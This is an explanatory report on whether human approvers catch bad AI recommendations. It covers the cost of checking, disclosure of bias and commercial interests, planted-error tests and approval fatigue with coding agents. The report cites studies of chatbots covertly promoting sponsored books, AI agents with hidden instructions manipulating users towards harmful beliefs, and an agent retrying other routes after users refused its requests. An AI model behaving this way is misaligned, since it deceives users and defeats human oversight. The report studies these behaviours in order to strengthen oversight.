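Suppose the hospital is ordering printer paper, where a bad recommendation wastes 200 euros and 10% of recommendations are bad. The manager's time costs 40 euros an hour. Comparing all the offers again takes an hour and exposes every error, so it saves 20 euros on average and costs 40. Checking the system's reasons takes ten minutes and exposes 60% of errors, so it saves 12 euros and costs about 7. Of the two checks, only the second is worthwhile. If it also took an hour, the manager would do better to accept the recommendation without checking.

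An explanation that the manager doesn't check can still sway them by sounding convincing. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. A persuasive explanation that nobody checks may therefore be worse than no explanation.

Better AI can make this problem worse. If only 1% of the paper recommendations were bad, even the ten-minute check would save just 1.20 euros. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research which finds that motivating people to oversee AI systems may become harder and more expensive for organisations as the systems become more reliable.

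Cohen and colleagues' results broadly fit this account. A reader checking a logic question can compare each step of the AI's reasoning with the argument on the page. Checking a visual puzzle means translating sentences back into shapes, which may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle. But the account doesn't explain why expert-written reasons helped much less than the AI's on the same logic questions. The AI's reasons may have been easier to follow, since participants rated them clearer (4.40 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the experts').

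In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the AI's reasons gave participants little to check. The facts about each student were already on the screen, and studying the AI's argument could not establish whether that student had passed. The account correctly predicts that reasons would increase reliance without improving accuracy. But the most persuasive style did not increase reliance the most, as it might have if the reasons' only effect were persuasion.

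The MIT Solve experiment was a more detailed test because evaluators judged each proposal on both objective and subjective criteria. *The Narrative AI Advantage* reports that giving reasons made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the AI on the objective criteria, which are easier to verify. On the subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if it gave reasons. Some of them may have clicked more because they already disagreed, so this doesn't prove that checking caused the overrides.

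Experts at MIT Solve responded to reasons much as other evaluators did, which is surprising if expertise makes checking easier. But the experts included anyone who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, and some may have known little about a particular proposal. The skin lesion study is more consistent with expertise making checking easier, since physicians could compare the AI's reasons with their own knowledge and lay people couldn't. However, the physicians were no more accurate with reasons than without them.

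People don't always choose the easiest way to check. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most initially graded the tests themselves and compared their grades with the AI's. This is thorough but removes most of the benefit of using AI, and a busy manager probably wouldn't keep it up.

The account also doesn't explain Wang's result. A record of similar cases contains no argument to check, but it gives the approver information about the system that isn't in the current recommendation.

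### True reasons for a bad recommendation

Even an easy check is useful only if bad recommendations tend to fail it. Logic questions suit such checks unusually well, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake. But a recommendation to buy from the worse of two suppliers can consist entirely of true statements. Supplier A may have a competitive price and a generous warranty, even though supplier B is better on both.

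Suppose the purchasing manager checks every reason for buying A's pumps and finds no errors. If 95% of good recommendations and 90% of bad ones pass this check, the chance that the recommendation is bad falls only from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

This is still above the hospital's threshold of about 9%, so the manager should refuse. If only 30% of bad recommendations passed, the chance would fall to 3.4% and the manager should approve.

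A direct comparison of suppliers A and B is more useful than a list of A's strengths. "A's warranty lasts three years and B's lasts four" is as easy to check as "A's warranty is generous", and it is much more likely to reveal a poor choice. An argument for B could also help, because the manager wouldn't have to search for A's weaknesses without help. In debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading arguments on both sides improved people's accuracy, while talking to a single AI advocate did not. According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers also propose testing reasons for and against each option.

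The effort of checking should matter for sources too, although none of these experiments varied the sources alone. A manager can compare a quoted sentence with supplier A's bid in seconds if the recommendation gives the page number. If it only links to the forty-page bid, the manager has to find the sentence, and many managers will probably just assume it's there.

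## Do approvers act when a bias or a hidden interest is disclosed?

If a commission or a bias determined the AI's recommendation of supplier A, the purchasing manager needs to know that as well as the stated reasons. In several experiments, disclosing this kind of information often made people more suspicious of the AI but usually had less effect on their decisions.

### Loan officers who chose not to look

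Chan asked 2,512 people recruited online to act as loan officers for a private US lender (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*). They reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000 loans from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

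Chan (2025) registered the design of *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* before collecting any data. The design included three versions of the explanation: one that described only vaguely how the AI worked, one that added the financial factors behind the high-risk rating, and one that also covered race and gender.

When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Chan puts the relative increase at 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Roughly three-quarters still didn't override the AI. The increase seems to reflect concern for fairness rather than doubt about the prediction, since it was the same after Chan accounted for how accurate participants expected the AI to be.

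Whether these overrides were right depends on the lender's standard. Approving a loan with a 90% chance of default is a mistake if the lender cares only about repayment, but it may be a correction if the lender refuses to penalise people for their race or gender. An organisation has to choose its standard before it can tell whether such a disclosure raised the detection rate or the false rejection rate.

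Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they had the option. Participants who received a $1.00 bonus only if the borrower repaid were more likely to look at the ratings than those who received a fixed $0.50 bonus, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. This gap almost vanished when race and gender were replaced with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. These participants were apparently avoiding an uncomfortable fact about race and gender, not explanations in general.

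If a dollar is enough to produce this effect, a purchasing manager whose annual bonus depends on savings may have a much stronger motive not to look. But the manager's employer might ask questions later, which Chan's participants didn't have to worry about. They did disapprove of deliberate ignorance in others. When they could cut the earnings of people who had accepted biased recommendations to earn a repayment bonus, they cut them by 13.3% on average. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender influenced the recommendations.

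### Explanations that people undervalue

In Chan's other experiment, which did not concern fairness, participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the borrower "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

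This news should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose the borrower has a 90% chance of default if the label rests on something other than the gap, but only a 10% chance if it rests on a gap that was really spent studying. A participant who assumes the borrower lost a job will predict default in either case, so the explanation doesn't help. A participant who knows about the certificate needs the explanation to tell which case applies. If the two cases are equally likely, that participant will be right 50% of the time without the explanation and 90% with it.

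Yet participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation after they learned about the certificate, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough. They offered 23.7% more after a short tutorial on the logic.

The hospital's manager could make the same mistake. Suppose the system rates supplier B as unreliable, and the manager knows that a flood closed B's warehouse last spring and delayed its deliveries. This knowledge is useful only if the manager finds out whether the rating is based on those delays. Otherwise, the manager may dismiss a sound warning or accept a mistaken one.

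However, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment with 752 people in which showing the AI's reasoning, whether brief or extensive, made participants trust the AI more and agree with it more often. They also made less use of what they knew and the AI didn't. The results may differ from Chan's because the explanations were of different kinds. Chan's explanation answered a single factual question, and participants could combine that answer with their own knowledge, while the AI's reasoning is an argument for accepting its answer.

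### A bias that works through a stand-in

A disclosure can name the factor that mattered and still leave the approver unaware of the bias. For example, a lender's AI might have no information about ethnicity but use postcodes as a proxy for it. The disclosure "The postcode lowered this applicant's score" would be accurate, but a loan officer might see nothing wrong with using postcodes.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The AI was a simple statistical model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men but only two of the five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's college instead, and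 the model marked people down for attending a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each factor contributed to the prediction.

After the first round, all participants learned that the model had favoured men. Some of those who had seen applicants' colleges also received a diagram showing how strongly each college was associated with women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. In the table, accepting an applicant means predicting on-time repayment.

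| Information added | Bias through gender | Bias through college |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of factors | People noticed more unfairness but accepted fewer women | People noticed no more unfairness and accepted fewer women |
| Disclosure of the bias, without the chart | No significant change | People noticed more unfairness if they also saw the diagram, but decisions were no fairer |
| Disclosure of the bias, with the chart | People accepted more women | People noticed more unfairness and accepted more women |

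Participants who saw only the chart often used it to justify the model's prediction. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". When participants knew about the bias, they could use the chart to see which predictions it had affected. Without the chart, they knew that the model was unfair but not which applicants to reconsider.

The disclosure may have done little more than offset the harm done by the chart. People who saw both the chart and the disclosure recognised the bias better than people who saw neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. No group judged the second round without a disclosure, so practice could explain part of the change between rounds. Some participants deferred to the model. One wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

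A better disclosure about postcodes would therefore give a loan officer these facts together: "The postcode lowered this score by 12 points. Most people there belong to an ethnic minority, and the system rejects them more often than other applicants with similar finances."

### "Sponsored" labels on a chatbot's suggestions

Advertisers usually disclose a commercial interest with a "Sponsored" label. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether such labels work in a conversation with a chatbot. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who weren't influenced would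 choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The detection score in the table's last column is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
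| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing a book first had little effect, but a chatbot that argued for it had a large effect. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot reported noticing any bias, and they were mostly right about which books it had promoted.

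The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score but lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95% interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so they may have helped somewhat. But even a fall of 12 points would leave the share near 50%, far above the 26.8% for the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the people with labels took part about two weeks after the people without them.

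Labels may have done so little because the chatbots undersold the other books as well as praising the sponsored ones. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to a book without a sponsor, and 42 points more likely to give it a perfunctory description. Both habits were more closely associated with the choice of a sponsored book than any form of praise was. The researchers didn't control which methods a chatbot used in a given conversation, so this doesn't prove that the methods caused the choices. But a label on a sponsored book can't correct an unfair description of its rivals. At the hospital, "Sponsored" beside supplier A's name wouldn't reveal that the system had played down B's longer warranty.

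Choosing a sponsored book wasn't necessarily a mistake. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest, and people who chose them were about as willing to keep them as people who chose other books. Readers who saw the labels may have reasonably decided they liked the book anyway. A purchasing manager with fixed criteria and 384,000 euros to spend might pay more attention to a label, but Salvi and colleagues tested only e-books.

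### When human advisers disclose a conflict

Research on human advisers had already given reasons to doubt that this kind of disclosure works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who knew about a bias still gave the advice too much weight, felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, or recognised manipulation without changing their behaviour.

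The best-known of these studies is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005). People estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When the researchers disclosed this conflict, the advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the estimators had been given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

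In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing now meant denying the adviser a benefit that both of them knew about. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

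It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI. Salvi and colleagues found that the labels hardly changed the chatbots' methods, so the chatbots, unlike the human advisers, did not exaggerate more. But some of them presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A company that has disclosed its commission might also feel free to give its system stronger sales instructions. The book experiment couldn't detect that because the researchers wrote the instructions. The manager probably feels less awkward refusing a computer program than a salesperson, though none of these experiments tested that.

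### Revealing the incentive during a conversation

Smith and colleagues got a much better result with a more detailed disclosure. They had 488 people ask an AI agent for advice on an everyday question, such as whether companies can be trusted with personal data. The agent had secret instructions to steer each person towards a harmful belief. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

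About half of the participants used an interface that disclosed the agent's manipulation. After the agent's third reply, a notice warned them that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

People who weren't given the disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the agent's view on a 100-point scale, while those who were given them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The group given the disclosures also had a lower average intention to act on at least some of the advice, at 3.23 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.24. The groups differed by about half a standard deviation on this measure and by 0.85 standard deviations in how ethical they considered the agent. Most people given the disclosures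 didn't confront the agent. They continued the conversation without any resistance in 40.5% of their messages and questioned its motives in only 4.6%.

Without help, few people notice a hidden incentive. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical choices after talking to an AI agent. When the agent had a hidden objective, people switched to a harmful financial option in about 60% of cases, compared with 28% or 36% for a neutral agent (the paper gives both figures). Yet among those who discussed money with an agent that had a simple hidden objective, 86.8% found it helpful and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

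Smith and colleagues' interface would be hard to build for a real product, because it read the manipulative agent's plan before each reply. They also had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

Even a good detector of tactics might not identify the conversations that change people's beliefs most. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) applied several existing detectors to 1,035 conversations between people and AI agents and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved. Nearly all the correlations were below 0.05 in size, and the largest, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was 0.137. The software company's own records would be a safer source for the hospital than the wording of a recommendation.

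More importantly for approvals, the experiment can't show whether people would also reject good advice that carried a warning, because every participant talked to a manipulative agent. One small sign that they might is that participants who had seen the disclosures became less inclined after the experiment to believe that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind, while the others hardly changed their view.

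### Which disclosures do people act on?

These experiments used different tasks and, apart from Chan's bonuses, seldom changed one feature of a disclosure while keeping everything else the same. Comparing them can still suggest what a good disclosure needs.

A disclosure probably needs to say specifically how the interest or bias affected the recommendation. The book readers learned only that a book had a sponsor. The people who resisted the manipulative agent could see which phrase was being used to push them and why. In the college experiment, people made fairer decisions only when they knew about the bias and could also see which applicants it had affected. For the hospital, "The operator has a commercial relationship with A" would be true but vague. A more useful disclosure would be "The operator earns 2% if you choose A, and it has instructed the system not to emphasise B's warranty."

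Timing probably matters too. At the end of the manipulation experiment, Smith and colleagues revealed the agent's incentive to everyone. People who hadn't seen an earlier disclosure lowered their average intention to act on the advice from 4.24 to 3.63. That was still higher than the 3.23 reported before the reveal by people who had seen one. The advice had presumably already persuaded some of those who learned of the incentive late. But a disclosure can come too early. Goyal and colleagues presented the diagram of colleges between the two rounds, and some participants later struggled to remember which colleges admitted both men and women. The diagram might have worked better beside each application. Good timing isn't enough by itself, since the book readers had a warning at the start and labels throughout.

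Incentives affect whether people look at a disclosure. If a manager's bonus depends on closing contracts quickly, the manager will probably rarely click a link marked "Why this recommendation?" Putting the information on the approval screen prevents the manager from avoiding it, but the bonus is still a reason to ignore it. The hospital would also need to ensure that the manager doesn't lose money by refusing a biased recommendation.

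Finally, people need an easy alternative. Chan's loan officers could act on what they had learned by approving both loans, which took nothing away from the safer borrower. After learning which books were sponsored, the book readers could keep their book or take $1, but they couldn't swap it for another. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from somewhere between 30% and 39%. More people might have changed their minds if they could have chosen from a new list without any promotion.

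The hospital can offer its manager something similar by running the system again without the sales instruction. The approval screen might read: "The operator earns 2% if you choose A. The system chose A in 150 of 200 runs with its sales instruction, and B in 130 of 200 runs without it." The screen could also show both bids' price, delivery and warranty beside this notice, with a button to approve either one.

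## How can an organisation tell whether its approvals catch anything?

The hospital has to measure whether its purchasing manager catches more bad recommendations when the approval screen mentions the operator's commission. It can't assume so just because that screen looks safer, and it can't find out from the records that organisations usually keep.

### Approval rates, reviewing time and signatures

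Both careful and careless review can produce a high approval rate. The Spanish police officers who followed their system in 95% of cases could have been doing either. Auditing the rejections helps a little. If the hospital finds that 6 of the 10 recommendations its manager rejected were bad, it knows that most of the rejections were justified, but not how many of the 90 approved recommendations were bad. The audit has to sample approvals too, which takes a lot of work, because if 4 of the 90 are bad, a random sample of 30 will contain only about one of them on average.

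Reviewing time is also a poor measure. A manager who approves a forty-page bid in two seconds clearly hasn't read it, but a long review doesn't show that the manager noticed anything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of what an AI agent had done. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy. Slowing people down doesn't reliably help either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research in which forcing people to search longer for rare, hard-to-see targets did not reduce the number they missed.

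A signed form shows that the manager is responsible for a decision and had a chance to object. It would look the same if the manager had signed it without reading it.

### Planting known errors

A better method is to plant errors. The hospital inserts recommendations that it knows are bad among the ordinary ones and counts how many the manager rejects. It also plants some that it knows are good, because a manager who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. To find out whether a particular disclosure helps, the hospital could proceed as follows:

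1. Experienced buyers go through past purchases without seeing any AI advice and pick out those in which one supplier was clearly better.
2. The hospital runs its system on these bids to produce good and bad recommendations. Some of the bad ones can contain a plain error, such as a wrong price. For others, the hospital puts the worse supplier's bid first, or adds a sales instruction, and keeps the cases in which this changes the recommendation.
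3. The software decides at random whether a manager sees each recommendation with the disclosure or without it.
4. The planted recommendations arrive among the real ones. If a manager approves a planted one, the software cancels it before any order goes out.
5. The hospital compares the detection and false rejection rates with and without the disclosure.

In the second step, the order of the bids determines the choice and the system writes its own reasons for it, so the planted recommendation should be about as convincing as a real one. Managers should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when.

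### What the sensitivity index means

The sensitivity index, d′, is 0 for a manager who rejects at random. For the one who rejects 6 of 10 bad recommendations and 4 of 90 good ones, it is

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.044) ≈ 0.25 − (−1.70) = 1.95.

Suppose each recommendation leaves the manager with some amount of doubt. Bad recommendations cause more doubt on average, but some good ones cause more doubt than some bad ones. The index, d′, is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 1.95, a randomly chosen bad recommendation will seem more doubtful to the manager than a randomly chosen good one about 92% of the time. If d′ is 0, this will happen half the time.

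The manager rejects a recommendation when their doubt about it passes a threshold. Lowering that threshold leads the manager to reject more bad recommendations and more good ones, but doesn't change d′. With the same d′ of 1.95, a more cautious manager would reject 8 bad recommendations and about 12 good ones. At the hospital's costs this would be cheaper, so the hospital needs to look at the threshold as well as d′.

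A high detection rate can mostly reflect caution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, gives the example of a 99% detection rate with a 58% false rejection rate. That is a d′ of about 2.1, hardly better than the hospital manager's.

The table uses invented results to show how the index separates a useful disclosure from one that only makes managers more suspicious.

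| What managers see | Bad ones rejected (of 100) | Good ones rejected (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 40 | 4 | 1.50 |
| "The operator has a commercial relationship with A" | 60 | 11 | 1.48 |
| "The system chooses B without its sales instruction" | 60 | 4 | 2.00 |

Both disclosures raise the detection rate by 20 percentage points, but only the second helps managers tell bad recommendations from good ones.

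### How many planted errors are enough?

Ten bad recommendations are far too few to measure how often a manager catches such errors. Catching 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and with a d′ from about 1.0 to 2.9. A manager with a true rate of 26% still has about a one-in-forty chance of catching 6 or more, and one with a true rate of 88% has about the same chance of catching 6 or fewer. If the manager catches 60 out of 100, the range for the detection rate narrows to about 50–70%.

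Comparing two versions of the screen requires even more test cases. If managers catch 60 of 100 errors with a disclosure and 40 of 100 without it, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 6 to 34 percentage points. If they catch 6 of 10 and 4 of 10, the interval runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 63. Even 100 good recommendations per version would not quite be enough to show that the vague disclosure in the table raised the false rejection rate from 4% to 11%.

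### Planted threats in airport baggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners with planted errors. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who catch too few of the planted threats.

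*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added threats to 2.9% of bags. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication. Reaching 0.9, which is preferable when a low score has consequences for someone's job, took between 357 and 728 threats per screener, depending on the period. Scores became less informative as the average detection rate approached its maximum, so a good test includes errors that people sometimes miss.

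Performance on planted threats also predicted performance on real objects. The airport ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which someone tried to smuggle a prohibited item through in a bag. Screeners found 79% of the items, and those who did better on planted threats were more likely to find the real items. But the planted threats were easier to spot, partly because some looked artificial, so a screener who catches 90% of them will probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

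Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′ because the system recorded no usable false alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, so a rejection isn't necessarily a false alarm. The hospital can avoid this problem by planting good recommendations too.

If the hospital planted bad recommendations at the airport's rate of 2.9%, it would need about 3,400 recommendations to include 100 planted ones. A manager who handles 100 a month would take nearly three years to review that many, so the hospital would have to combine results from several managers or share a test with other hospitals.

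### Rare errors are easier to miss

The hospital could save time by making half the recommendations in a test bad, but the test would probably overstate how often staff catch bad recommendations in normal work, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In an artificial baggage search task described by Chen and Howe, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies for this effect, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

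Planting errors might therefore improve reviews as well as measure them, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and Howe tested the idea as a replacement for having two radiologists read every mammogram. They assigned each image one initial reader instead of two and used the time saved to show extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants detected more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they became better at telling images with a target from those without (measured as d′). However, the participants were volunteers searching for letters or blurred ovals, and two earlier studies of professionals found better sensitivity after bursts of frequent targets. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a study in which airport screeners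 improved when threats were common and stayed better when threats became rare again.

A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but those that remain can be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined how well people catch false matches by face recognition systems. At the strictest setting, the systems made fewer errors, but reviewers' detection rate fell by more than half compared with looser settings. The detection rate also differed between systems of similar accuracy. The hospital should therefore plant new errors whenever its system changes, because mistakes from the old version may be too easy to catch.

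### When approvals come by the hundred

An AI agent that carries out long tasks may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

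To test whether approvals catch errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the most likely explanation, though testers who click through requests quickly would also be more likely to reach 50 requests.

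Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless requests. If they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests in general, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6% of harmless requests too, it would be 0. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test that measured both kinds of error, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

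Airport screeners tire quickly too. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners' detection rate started to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, a d′ of about 1.8. They spent roughly 8 seconds on each decision. However, unwanted actions were common and the descriptions were in plain language, so the result is little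 evidence of how well people would judge their hundredth technical command of the day.

Fewer requests didn't make people more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so asking approvers whether they feel in control can't replace a test.

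Approvers' general carefulness is also a poor guide to whether their approvals catch anything. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who didn't. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so many would struggle to reconstruct a mistake.

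Some requests give people too little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

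A test should also check what happens after a rejection. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent kept trying other ways to reach the same goal. If the agent eventually succeeds, the test should count the error as missed.

An organisation can reduce the number of approval requests by having people approve a whole plan before the agent starts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions this option alongside warnings about irreversible actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they seem to read plans more closely than individual requests. An organisation could plant bad plans to check whether people reject the right ones.

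### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

The hospital could ask its manager to choose a supplier before seeing the system's recommendation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order in two experiments in which people judged defendants in criminal cases. Incorrect AI support affected people's judgments, particularly when they received it before judging for themselves.

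Incorrect AI advice can often lead people to get a case wrong that they would have got right on their own. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants decided whether grids contained more dark or light cells. The AI's advice was wrong on one type of grid. People without AI misclassified 4% of these grids, while people with AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had been warned about AI errors.

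But an early judgment can also make people ignore good advice. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they read the summaries first. When people had already read the reviews, the summary often didn't change their opinion.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) combined an independent first judgment with planted errors. Twelve experts scored teaching videos independently, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

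The experts revised their own scores only 21% of the time after seeing an AI score with a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct one. Leaving a score alone was often the right response to an error, since the expert already had an independent answer. No group saw the AI's scores first, so the experiment can't show how much making their own judgment first helped the experts.

Recording a first judgment also makes overrides much easier to interpret. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, if a person's first choice matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether that person relied on the AI. Suppose the manager and the system initially disagree on 20 of 100 purchases, and the system is wrong on 8 of those 20. If the manager switches to the system's choice in 6 of the 8 cases and in 9 of the other 12, the switching rate is 75% in both groups, so the manager is deferring to the system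 without telling its good advice from its bad.

The main drawback is that the manager has to spend time on the comparison the system was supposed to do. An hour of this work costs more than it saves on printer paper, but on the pump contract it pays for itself if the manager catches just 1% more of the bad recommendations. People may also dislike the extra step. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that measures to reduce overreliance often make a system less usable and its users less satisfied. The hospital could limit the extra work by asking for a first judgment only on expensive contracts and a random sample of the rest.

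### Requiring a written reason

Organisations can also require approvers to explain each decision in writing. US agencies have long had to do this. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the law made agencies keep records and give reasons because courts couldn't easily judge whether the experts were right. Courts increasingly reviewed the records and reasons instead of the substance of the decision. The paperwork also grew. Changing one number in the air quality standard for fine particles took three years and produced a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a "concise general statement".

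Caputo makes a legal and historical argument, and none of this evidence shows whether writing a reason helps someone catch a bad AI recommendation. It could help the purchasing manager notice that B's warranty is longer, but the manager could also write "A offers the best overall value" a hundred times, perhaps copying it from the recommendation. If the hospital requires a reason only for refusals, it gives the manager an incentive to approve.

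Writing reasons for 100 purchases, at three minutes each, would take five hours and cost 200 euros, which is little compared with the cost of one bad contract. For an agent that makes 100 requests a day, the writing would take five hours every day. Before adopting the rule, the hospital could require reasons for a random half of its planted recommendations and see whether d′ improves.

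## What do current laws require the approver to be shown?

The main US and EU rules on AI oversight don't require the hospital to show its purchasing manager anything, because they don't cover the purchase of infusion pumps. They do cover some decisions about patients, borrowers and job applicants, but even there, few detailed requirements on what an approver must see are in force as of December 2026. The clearest right to an explanation belongs to the person affected by a decision, who usually isn't the approver.

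### Medical software in the United States

Suppose a program recommends treatments to a kidney specialist in a US hospital. If the program counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it and may have to review it before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software that meets four criteria:

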